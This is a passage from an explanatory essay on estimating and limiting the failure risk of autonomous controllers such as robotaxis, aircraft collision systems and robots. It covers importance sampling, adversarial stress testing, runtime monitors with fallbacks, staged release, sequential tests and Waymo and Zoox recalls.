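3. To find a failure, they drew a batch of realistic starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated this until it failed. Each batch had 10,000 conditions for the humanoid and 1,000 for driving.
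4. To estimate p, they drew realistic starting conditions one at a time, accepted each with probability f(x)^α, and ran the agent only on those they accepted.
5. They gave each failure a weight of 1/f(x)^α, averaged over all the runs, and multiplied by the mean of f^α over a large sample of realistic conditions.

If the predictor is accurate, α = 1/2 gives the most precise estimate. For two equally common starting poses with failure probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, the test then includes the riskier pose ten times as often as the other, compared with 100 times as often for α = 1.

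The predictor learns from earlier versions of the agent because the finished one fails too rarely to provide enough examples. The humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and running the finished version for the same number of episodes would have produced about three falls. The earlier, weaker versions fell much more often, and mostly from poses similar to those that make the finished agent fall. The predictor can overestimate every risk by the same factor without harm, because the ranking of poses stays the same and the last step cancels the error.

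The driving agent steered a car around tracks in a racing simulator, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. This table gives the number of episodes each method needed.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate p within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
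| Estimate p within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two rows are for 95% confidence. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing but 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,000 times faster but estimating the failure probability p only 34 times faster. Estimation sped up less because it has to account for every kind of situation in which the controller is likely to fail, not just the first one found.

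The predictor also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 of which random testing could not rank. With it, they found a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing. They couldn't just take the last version, because reliability didn't improve steadily during training.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had also measured the humanoid's failure rate directly, over 20 million random episodes. The same check on a car that fails once in 100 million miles would take about 20 billion simulated miles.

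The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the failures look nothing alike. Waymo's school-bus fault is a failure it could miss. Earlier software had waited for school buses without this fault, so a predictor trained on those versions would probably have rated encounters with them as safe. The test would then have included few school buses, and the estimate of p would probably have been too low.

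In *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, a guess about where catastrophes occur must contain a "grain of truth", which means it gives every dangerous situation at least a known fraction of the weight it deserves. The number of tests needed then depends on that fraction, not on how small a risk the developers will tolerate. According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find. In the toy example, a tester who tested only in low sun would fail this condition, because half of the failures would occur in normal light.

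### Finding the most likely way to fail

To fix a controller, developers need to know how it is most likely to fail, as well as how often it fails. Finding just any failure doesn't help much, because almost any system will fail in a sufficiently hostile environment. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable failure.

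Their method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the environment, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. The adversary's reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

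Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so two disturbances with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 score the same as one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Once the adversary has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one. The penalty for missing lets the adversary learn from near misses, whereas Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed.

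Lee and colleagues searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three.

Many of the two-aircraft failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot manoeuvring sharply against the system's instruction before obeying it. One of the three-aircraft failures mattered more. The aircraft coordinated in pairs, and each received conflicting messages from the other two, so the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate and they stayed level with one another. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

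The 18% is far higher than the failure rate in randomly simulated encounters because an adversary chose the pilots' manoeuvres. In nearly 6 million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one in 5,700, so the search found failures about 1,000 times as often.

A variant of the method compares two systems by looking for situations in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues ran it on 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer could also use this comparison to test a software update, by searching for situations that the old release handles and the new one doesn't. It could have exposed the school-bus fault, if the simulator included stopped school buses.

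Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) recommends the method for spacecraft that adapt to unfamiliar conditions, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships.

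### Simulated traffic that causes trouble

A short humanoid episode can be described by its starting condition, but danger on a road can arise at any point in a trip. Dense reinforcement learning, which Shuo Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, trains simulated drivers in the surrounding traffic to create that danger. Moments that could lead to a crash are so rare in ordinary driving data that a network learns very little from them. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful stretches and trained only on the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light.

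Researchers tested real cars among virtual traffic on two tracks in Michigan. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method can reduce the miles needed by 99.99%. That would cut RAND's 11 billion miles to 1.1 million, but only if the simulated traffic were realistic.

In October 2026, members of the same group published a two-part assessment that an outside body could use on any company's car without access to its software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of basic skills, similar to a driving test, and a longer drive through simulated traffic. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

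The skills test covers 14 abilities, including turning left across traffic and reacting to a car that cuts in. Each has between 33 and 99 cases, which the car attempts three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues graded difficulty by how hard the car would have to brake, using 11,701 recorded cut-ins as a guide. They left out trivial cases and those in which no car could avoid a collision.

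Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the left-turn skill, although it collided in fewer than 3% of those cases.

Liu and colleagues attach 95% confidence to a pass. Unlike the confidence from a long random test, theirs depends on the assumption that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a braking distance but less so for a neural network, which can fail in a very small region, as one of the CartPole controllers did.

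The longer drive uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. At each moment, the simulator considers what every nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make each manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at each step:

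W = Π P(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here sₖ is the traffic situation at step k, uₖ is what the other vehicles do, P is the probability of those actions in natural traffic and q is their probability in the test. If a human driver would run a particular red light once in 100,000 times and the simulated driver does so once in 100, a resulting crash counts as 0.001 of a crash.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track. Its estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of one per 333,000 miles. The test also exposed faults the researchers had not been looking for. After steering around a vehicle that edged into a roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck, and its developers fixed the fault once they heard about it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to let another car through because its prediction software did not account for the other car's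 red light.

These results show that the method can find faults, but Autoware crashed too often to show how well the method measures rare crashes. At one crash per 332 miles, 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have had a 95% chance of including a crash. Waymo's cars would be a much harder test of the method.

The assessment could also miss whole classes of failure, because the simulator identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It may therefore rate a situation as harmless when only the car's software would handle it badly, although it still produces some situations rated harmless.

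Liu and colleagues also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of every object. Their test therefore could not reveal perception failures such as the Cruise taxi's failure to detect the woman underneath it or Waymo's failure to recognise roadworks. The crash rate of one per 332 miles is an estimate for a car with perfect perception. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated camera and sensor data, but the realism of that data would also need checking.

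### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator can produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality, as well as miss ones that would. Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by running simulated human drivers on the virtual track and comparing the drivers' crash rate with five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, and the real rate was 3.00.

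The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes ignore a nearby vehicle for a while, and the researchers adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. The close match therefore shows that the adjustment worked, not that the simulator would correctly predict the crash rate in another city or for a driverless car. Human drivers may also react differently to a driverless car, for instance by following too closely because they don't expect it to brake.

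A better check uses data that wasn't used to build the simulator. Developers could fit the simulator to crashes in one city and test whether it predicts crashes in another. They could also use it to predict how often a new release will have minor crashes, then compare the prediction with the release's record on the road. At their present rate and mileage, Waymo's cars are in about 33 crashes with a less serious injury each quarter. If a simulator had predicted 17, the company would know within three months that the simulator was badly wrong. A simulator that passed this check could still be wrong about fatal crashes, which may have different causes.

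Testers can also use a few expensive real tests to correct many cheap simulated ones. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, start from the problem that some simulated failures never happen on the real system, while some scenarios that look safe in simulation go badly wrong. They fit a model to the real tests and adjust its predictions for each group of similar scenarios:

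corrected risk = model's mean risk + β × (simulator's mean over many scenarios − its mean over the few scenarios used for the model's mean)

Suppose the model gives a mean risk of 0.30 for a few scenarios, and the simulator gives 0.20 for the same scenarios but 0.26 over a much larger sample. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, so with β = 0.5 the corrected risk is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.26 − 0.20) = 0.33. The method sets β according to how closely the simulator's results follow the model's predictions, so a simulator that is uninformative about the real system has little effect on the estimate.

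How much this helps depends on the simulator. When Parashar and colleagues used replays of recorded drives to predict failures in a fuller driving simulation, the two correlated at only about 0.15 in the dangerous scenarios, and the replays helped little. On a camera-perception task that paired real street scenes with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the copies raised the share of failures the model could predict from 18% to 49%.

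They also compared their method with an existing one on a four-legged robot, running 30 tests with each. Both found failures, but only theirs found any of the most severe ones. Their method spreads tests across unfamiliar scenarios, because a search that only tests the scenarios with the highest predicted risk tends to keep finding the same failure.

The October assessment also included physical tests. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware around the track among virtual vehicles and saw a similar variety of crashes, although they again bypassed Autoware's perception. They also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving in ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla used its own cameras and passed all ten. Ten cases are far too few to reveal a rare failure, and the researchers meant only to show that such tests are feasible.

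### When a search finds nothing

Adaptive stress testing found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether no near-collision was possible in those encounters or the search missed one. A longer search would be less likely to miss one, but nobody could say how much less likely without knowing how well the search covers the possible failures.

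A valid estimate of p is stronger evidence because it accounts for how often each situation occurs. After 3 million random failure-free episodes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per million episodes. The same calculation would be meaningless for 3 million failure-free attempts by an adversary, because they may all be variations on one manoeuvre. Those attempts might be better evidence than the random episodes if the adversary is good at finding failures, or almost worthless if it searches the wrong situations.

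Importance sampling can also produce no failures, in which case both the estimated failure rate and its error bar are zero. Testers can guard against this by drawing half of the episodes at random from realistic conditions. If the test has 6 million episodes and none fails, the 3 million random ones support an upper limit of one failure per million, even if the predictor was useless. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running random tests alongside the guided method and using the random tests' estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

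A failure that testers can reproduce on the real system proves that the controller can fail, whereas a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that it can't. But testers can't infer the failure probability p just from finding a failure. A guided search can find a humanoid's fall in 33 episodes even when the failure rate is one in 110,000.

Fixing every failure that a search has found doesn't prove the controller safe. Uesato and colleagues tested finished agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually found a failure sooner than random testing did, but one humanoid agent passed all of those cases and still fell when started in other poses.

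## Lowering the stakes with fallbacks and staged release

Developers won't find every failure before deployment, but they can make the remaining ones less harmful. A fallback, such as a safe stop or a human who takes over, can prevent an accident when the controller makes a mistake. A small first release limits how many accidents an undiscovered fault can cause. Either measure can make deployment worth the risk without any improvement in the controller.

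### When to hand over

A fallback needs something to trigger it, usually a monitor that estimates how likely the controller is to fail in the next unit of operation. Call that estimate p̂, and let d be the cost of handing over, including delay, a remote operator's time and any risk from the fallback itself. Letting the controller carry on has an expected failure cost of p̂C, so the system should hand over when

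p̂C > d

p̂ > d/C

Suppose a death cancels the benefit of 100 million taxi miles, and a handover cancels the benefit of 10. The taxi should then hand over whenever the chance of a fatal crash in the next mile exceeds 1 in 10 million. At that threshold, nearly every handover turns out to be unnecessary, but 10 million of them do no more harm than the one death they prevent.

Real monitors miss some failures and raise some false alarms. If a monitor misses a fraction m of the controller's failures and raises false alarms at a rate of f per unit, deployment pays when, approximately,

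b > fd + mpC

This leaves out the cost of justified handovers, which is tiny when p is small. The table uses the same costs as before, for a controller that would kill someone once in a million miles (p = 10⁻⁶).

| Share of failures the monitor misses (m) | Failure cost per mile | Most false alarms deployment can bear |
|---|---|---|
| All (no monitor) | 100b | None, already a loss |
| 1 in 10 | 10b | None, already a loss |
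| 1 in 100 | 1b | None, breaks even without any |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1b | One per 11 miles |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01b | One per 10 miles |

With m = 0.001, the expected loss from failures falls from 100b to 0.1b per mile, which makes the same controller worth deploying. Reducing m further adds little, because false alarms then account for nearly all of the remaining loss. Developers can't choose m and f separately, though, because lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more harmless miles.

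### When the monitor makes the same mistake

The fraction m covers only the controller's own failures, which may also be the hardest cases for the monitor. Suppose 1% of these failures have a cause that neither the controller nor the monitor can detect, and the monitor misses only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Then m is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. The failure cost is 1.1b per mile, so the taxi loses money even if the monitor never raises a false alarm.

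In Salako and Muhammad's example design, a "doer" plans the driving, a "checker" reviews its intermediate and final outputs, and a selector switches to a fallback if the checker rejects them. A checker that takes its list of nearby objects from the doer can't react to a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

Separate sensors help, but only with the events they can detect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault in cars from Zoox, another American robotaxi company. In rare cases, a stationary car could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off, much as the Cruise taxi did not detect the woman underneath it. If the car had knocked the person down, a parallel system would detect the impact and alert the company's remote staff, but that system would not help someone who had fallen over next to the car without being hit.

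Proving that m is 0.001 is also difficult. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 real failures in a row. At one failure per million miles, that takes 3 billion miles, or 15 years at Waymo's present pace. Simulated failures are quicker to produce, but they may not include the situations that both programs mishandle. The difficulty of testing is a good reason to prefer a monitor simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

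### When the fallback is dangerous too

A robot arm can usually stop, and a taxi can usually pull over, although stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. An aircraft's fallback must be a pilot or another controller that can fly it safely until it lands. If a fallback kills someone once in 10 million handovers, that risk alone adds 10b to the expected loss from each handover. In the taxi example this doubles d, so the system can tolerate only half as many false alarms.

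The same problem limits formal guarantees. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that blocks risky actions in four simulated driving tasks. Each episode has a risk budget B. At step t of T, with S of the budget already spent, the most risk the shield allows is about

g × (B − S)/(T − t)

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With g = 1 and a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the shield starts by allowing 0.1 per step. If the car uses only 2 in the first 50 steps, the allowance rises to 8/50, or 0.16 per step. When the controller proposes an action that exceeds the allowance, the shield replaces it with the one that has the lowest predicted risk of getting too close to another vehicle.

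The average collision rate fell by 92%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The cars often drove closer to others than before, so the shield didn't prevent collisions just by making them keep their distance. But Tomashevskiy's proof that every action stays within the allowance assumes that an acceptable fallback always exists, and a car boxed in at high speed may not have one. Removing 92% of failures would also be far from enough in the taxi example, where the remaining 8% would cost about 8b a mile.

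### Setting the threshold on a robot

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied robots that act only when they are confident enough. A classifier identifies what a person is doing and gives an uncertainty score, and the robot defers to a fallback if the score is above a threshold. They chose the threshold that minimises

(cost of an error × error rate when acting × share of cases acted on) + (cost of deferring × share deferred)

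The best threshold was 1.0, which accepts every prediction, when the penalty for an error was only slightly larger than the penalty for a deferral. It fell to 0.236 when the penalty for an error was 20 times as large, and the robot then deferred often. The choice of threshold mattered far more than the method of measuring uncertainty. On one dataset, the other methods tested made the same decision as the simplest one at least about 98% of the time.

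Even a ratio of 20 is tiny compared with the taxi's, where a death is treated as 10 million times as bad as a handover. On that same dataset, the classifier was wrong 36.5% of the time overall and 19.9% of the time on the tenth of cases where it was most confident. Acting on that tenth is better than deferring only if an error is less than about five times as bad as a deferral. Scores like these can save a household robot some wasted effort, but they are far too unreliable to guard against deaths.

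In a simple simulation, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2% as the robot acted on more of its predictions. Having the robot drive straight on as its fallback, instead of waiting, caused many more collisions. The confidence scores were also little better than chance at detecting activities missing from the training data. A monitor based on the controller's own confidence may therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, when a fallback is most needed.

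### Making mistakes reversible

Developers can also lower C itself by making mistakes easy to undo. *Agentic Data Environments* proposes this for software agents that work in company databases. The agent works on a branch, an isolated copy of the data, and its changes reach the live database only if the result is acceptable. If the agent deletes the customer table, the company discards the branch and the live table is unaffected.

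The benefit depends on the failures that nobody can undo. Suppose a failure costs $5 million, but the company can reverse 99% of failures for $5,000 each. The average cost is then

0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000 ≈ $55,000

With the branches, an agent that saves $5 per task breaks even at about one failure in 11,000 tasks, rather than one in a million. The 1% of failures that are irreversible now account for about 90% of the cost, so the company should focus on those next.

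The company needs to branch both the database and the running program. If it branches only the database, the program may keep an outdated copy of the tables, and if it branches only the program, its trial changes reach the real data. Current databases also perform poorly with the number of branches that agents create. None of the five tested in the paper completed its benchmark. In a 1,000-step search with a two-hour limit, one finished 3% of the steps and another finished 17%. These look like engineering problems that better software can solve.

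Leaks are harder to handle because nobody can recall data that has left the company. For these, the paper suggests rules that the database enforces before it releases anything, which caused almost no slowdown in tests on five database engines. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were poor substitutes, scoring only 0.4 out of 1 at spotting queries that broke a simple rule. Newer models may well do better, but a rule in the database doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Checking one query at a time can still miss a leak. For example, a department's total expenses with and without one employee are each harmless alone, but the difference reveals what that employee spent.

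### Buying information with a small release

A taxi fleet's actions can't be discarded like code changes on a branch, but a company can start with a few cars and accept the expected loss in order to learn whether to add more.

The developer in the earlier example is 99% sure that a car kills someone once in a billion miles, but sees a 1% chance that the rate is one per 10,000. At $50 million per death, that 1% chance is enough to make a full release lose money on average. The company could instead drive 50,000 miles with 20 cars and stop at the first death. The chance of a death is about 1%, so the expected accident cost is about $500,000. If no one dies, the developer's mean estimate of the failure rate falls below the break-even limit, and expansion becomes worthwhile. If the car's true rate is one death per billion miles, driving 200 million miles a year would then be worth $90 million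 annually.

Capping the number of cars matters because companies take time to react. If the bad case is true and the company needs a day to stop its cars, a fleet of 4,000 would kill about 55 people in that day, while a fleet of 20 would have about a one in four chance of killing anyone.

To limit the expected accident cost of a stage to L, the company can cap its length at

N = L/(E[p] × C)

where E[p] is the developer's current mean for the failure rate. After the clean trial, a $500,000 limit allows a stage of about 1.3 million miles, and if that is clean too, the next can be about 10 million. Real doubts don't disappear so quickly. Fifty thousand miles can expose a fault that kills once in 10,000 miles, but reveal almost nothing about one that kills once in 10 million.

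A weakness of this argument is that pedestrians share the risk of gathering the information, while the company gets most of the profit. Starting with a human driver ready to take over reduces that risk, as long as the driver keeps paying attention.

### Confidence for the next stage only

Staged release also reduces the amount of operation that the initial evidence has to cover. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an airliner type that might make 1,000 test flights before certification and may then make 100 million or more in service. No test programme could justify confidence over that whole lifetime. The paper argues that regulators need confidence only for, say, the first six months and the few aircraft flying then. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

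Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini have developed this idea for self-driving cars and call it "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, conservative Bayesian inference gives each stage a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited "confidence horizon". The bound rises as safe operation accumulates.

A simplified version shows why it can work. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. After r units without failure, the chance of completing another n is

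[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(r+n)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^r]

where p is the failure probability if there is a fault. The assessor doesn't know p, so they use whichever value gives the lowest answer. The table compares this with an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

| Length of next stage | All rates equally likely | At least 90% confident of no fault |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth of the clean operation so far | 90% | 99.6% |
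| The same as the clean operation so far | 50% | 97.4% |
| Nine times the clean operation so far | 10% | 92.9% |

The second assessor can let the fleet double its total mileage at each stage with reasonable confidence, while the first has to increase mileage very slowly. But the 90% has to be based on evidence other than the road record, such as verification of a simple backup system. If the software causes even one failure, that proves it has a fault, and the assessor has to start again with a weaker case.

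### Checking the results as they arrive

A company releasing cars in stages will check its results every day, but ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for repeated checks. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, is developing confidence sequences for reinforcement learning. These keep their guarantee no matter when the analyst stops. His versions are approximations that need large samples, so they don't suit a record with two or three deaths.

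For rare failures, an exact test can compare two explanations of the record. Let p₀ be the limit, and suppose the company hopes to show that its cars fail a fifth as often. After k deaths in n miles, the evidence in the cars' favour is

(1/5)^k × e^(0.8 × p₀ × n)

The company can declare that the cars meet the limit as soon as this ratio reaches 20. If their true rate is at or above the limit, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the company checks it. This follows from a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939.

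For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, the test needs about 375 million miles without a death, compared with 300 million for a test of fixed length. Each death adds about 200 million more. The test is modestly longer, but it lets testers check the results at any time and removes the temptation to extend a failed test and claim that the longer length was planned.

### When to withdraw

A company can use the same method to decide when to withdraw a fleet. If it tests for a death rate five times the limit p₀, the ratio after k deaths in n miles is 5^k × e^(−4 × p₀ × n). The company withdraws the fleet if the ratio reaches 20, which happens if there are two deaths in the first 5.6 million miles, three in the first 46 million or four in the first 86 million. A fleet that meets the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever being withdrawn this way.

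A company should often act sooner. For the developer who gave a serious fault a 1% probability, a single death after 10,000 miles raises that probability to 99.7%. An incident that harms nobody can also justify acting if it reveals a mistake that every car would make.

The company can sometimes restrict the service instead of withdrawing the whole fleet. The handover rule applies again, with d now the benefit lost by the restriction. At 200 million miles a year and $0.50 a mile, stopping every taxi costs about $274,000 a day if the passengers have no alternative. Valuing a death at $50 million, a full stop is justified if the fault has more than a 1 in 180 chance of killing someone each day. If the fault matters on only 2% of the miles, closing that part of the service is justified when the chance is above about 1 in 9,000. Companies should therefore be much quicker to restrict where or when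 their cars operate than to shut down.

Waymo's flood recall followed this pattern. According to NHTSA, the company restricted driving the day an empty car entered floodwater and decided on a recall four days later. It was slower with school buses. NHTSA dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, but Waymo didn't decide to deploy an urgent fix until 30 October, and rolled it out from 5 to 17 November. After the rollout, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating when pupils were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether the company had done so and noted that the district's letter listed 19 incidents. By the calculation above, pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have cost Waymo little.

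### One fault in every car

A fault found in one of a company's cars is usually present in all of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers Zoox cars that crossed lane lines near intersections, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox cars that might not detect heavy smoke. The table lists these recalls with Waymo's others between May 2025 and July 2026.

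| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Period the recall covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | March 2022 to November 2024 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still stopped | August to November 2025 |
| Zoox, December 2025 | 332 | Crossed lane lines near intersections | March to December 2025 |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater | March 2022 to April 2026 |
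| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | Might not detect heavy smoke | April to July 2026 |

In all four of its filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars with the school-bus fault within 12 days, faster than any safety campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers.

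The periods in the last column show two ways a staged release can miss a fault. The school-bus fault came with the August 2025 update, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The first known event came about a week later, so the earlier, smaller stage evidently hadn't exposed the fault. The flood recall goes back four years, to when the fleet was far smaller, and Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles before the event that led to the recall. A longer first stage might have caught the school-bus fault, but no reasonable first stage would have lasted long enough to find the flood fault.

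### When the fix doesn't work

A repair is also an untested update, so the company should release it in stages too. For example, NHTSA describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again after the seven cars drove between cones in May, and began to resume it on 25 June with updated software.

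On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

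The school-bus repair is in doubt as well. Waymo said that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district counted five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was complete. These incidents show that the problem continued after the update, but they don't prove that the update made no difference, because the fleet has grown and people may now report incidents more often.

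A sensible rule is to treat each return to service as a new first stage, with a small fleet and a failure count that restarts at zero. The test also has to include variations on the original fault. Checking the April repair only against planned closures and ramp signs would have revealed little about how the controller handled cones.

### How far old miles count

If every software update reset the count of miles driven to zero, no company could ever prove much about safety. But counting all the old miles in full would also be wrong, because the update may have made the software worse.

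*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much earlier evidence can count after driving conditions change. In its example, an assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the car meets a demanding engineering goal, and 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse for it than the old ones. The assessor then tests the claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions and no evidence from the old ones, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to 89.9%, but further old evidence adds almost nothing.

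The ceiling exists because evidence from the old version can't show whether an update made the car less safe. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an update raised the death rate to one per 10 million miles. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ per mile to the mean, which equals the break-even limit, even if the previous version drove 100 billion miles without a death. About 24 million miles without a death on the new version would cut the 10% to 1%, provided that the alternative is a very safe car. Driving that far takes about six weeks at Waymo's pace, so a company that makes risky updates more often than that would never collect enough miles on one version before releasing the next.

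A move to a new city raises the same problem. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated how much an insurer should rely on each city's own record. The data cover 648 Waymo crashes, many of them minor, over an estimated 116 million miles. Jang combines each city's rate with the overall average:

estimate = Z × city's own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate

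| City | Miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 million | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 million | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 million | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 million | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The cities differ too much for one average rate to predict crashes well in all of them. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, a single pooled rate did far worse than models that allowed for differences between cities. A more elaborate model, which gives the most weight to data from the cities with the most similar roads and traffic, did no better than a simpler one that ignores similarity. Jang calculates that detecting an advantage over one rival measure of similarity would take about twelve cities.

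The model's predictions are very imprecise for a city without any record. Its 95% range runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles for Miami, and from 0.2 to 3.9 for Denver. The middle estimates, about 0.7 for Miami and 1.0 for Denver, look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.9. This is probably because the model treats a new city's software as an average version, although the version behind most of the recorded crashes had a much higher rate.

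A company can soon correct such guesses about minor crashes from its local driving. Three crashes in the first million miles would triple Jang's estimate for Miami, and no crashes at all would cut it by more than half. A million miles without a death would hardly change an estimate of the death rate, so for that risk a company entering a new city has to rely on its record elsewhere, on simulation and on keeping the first fleet small.
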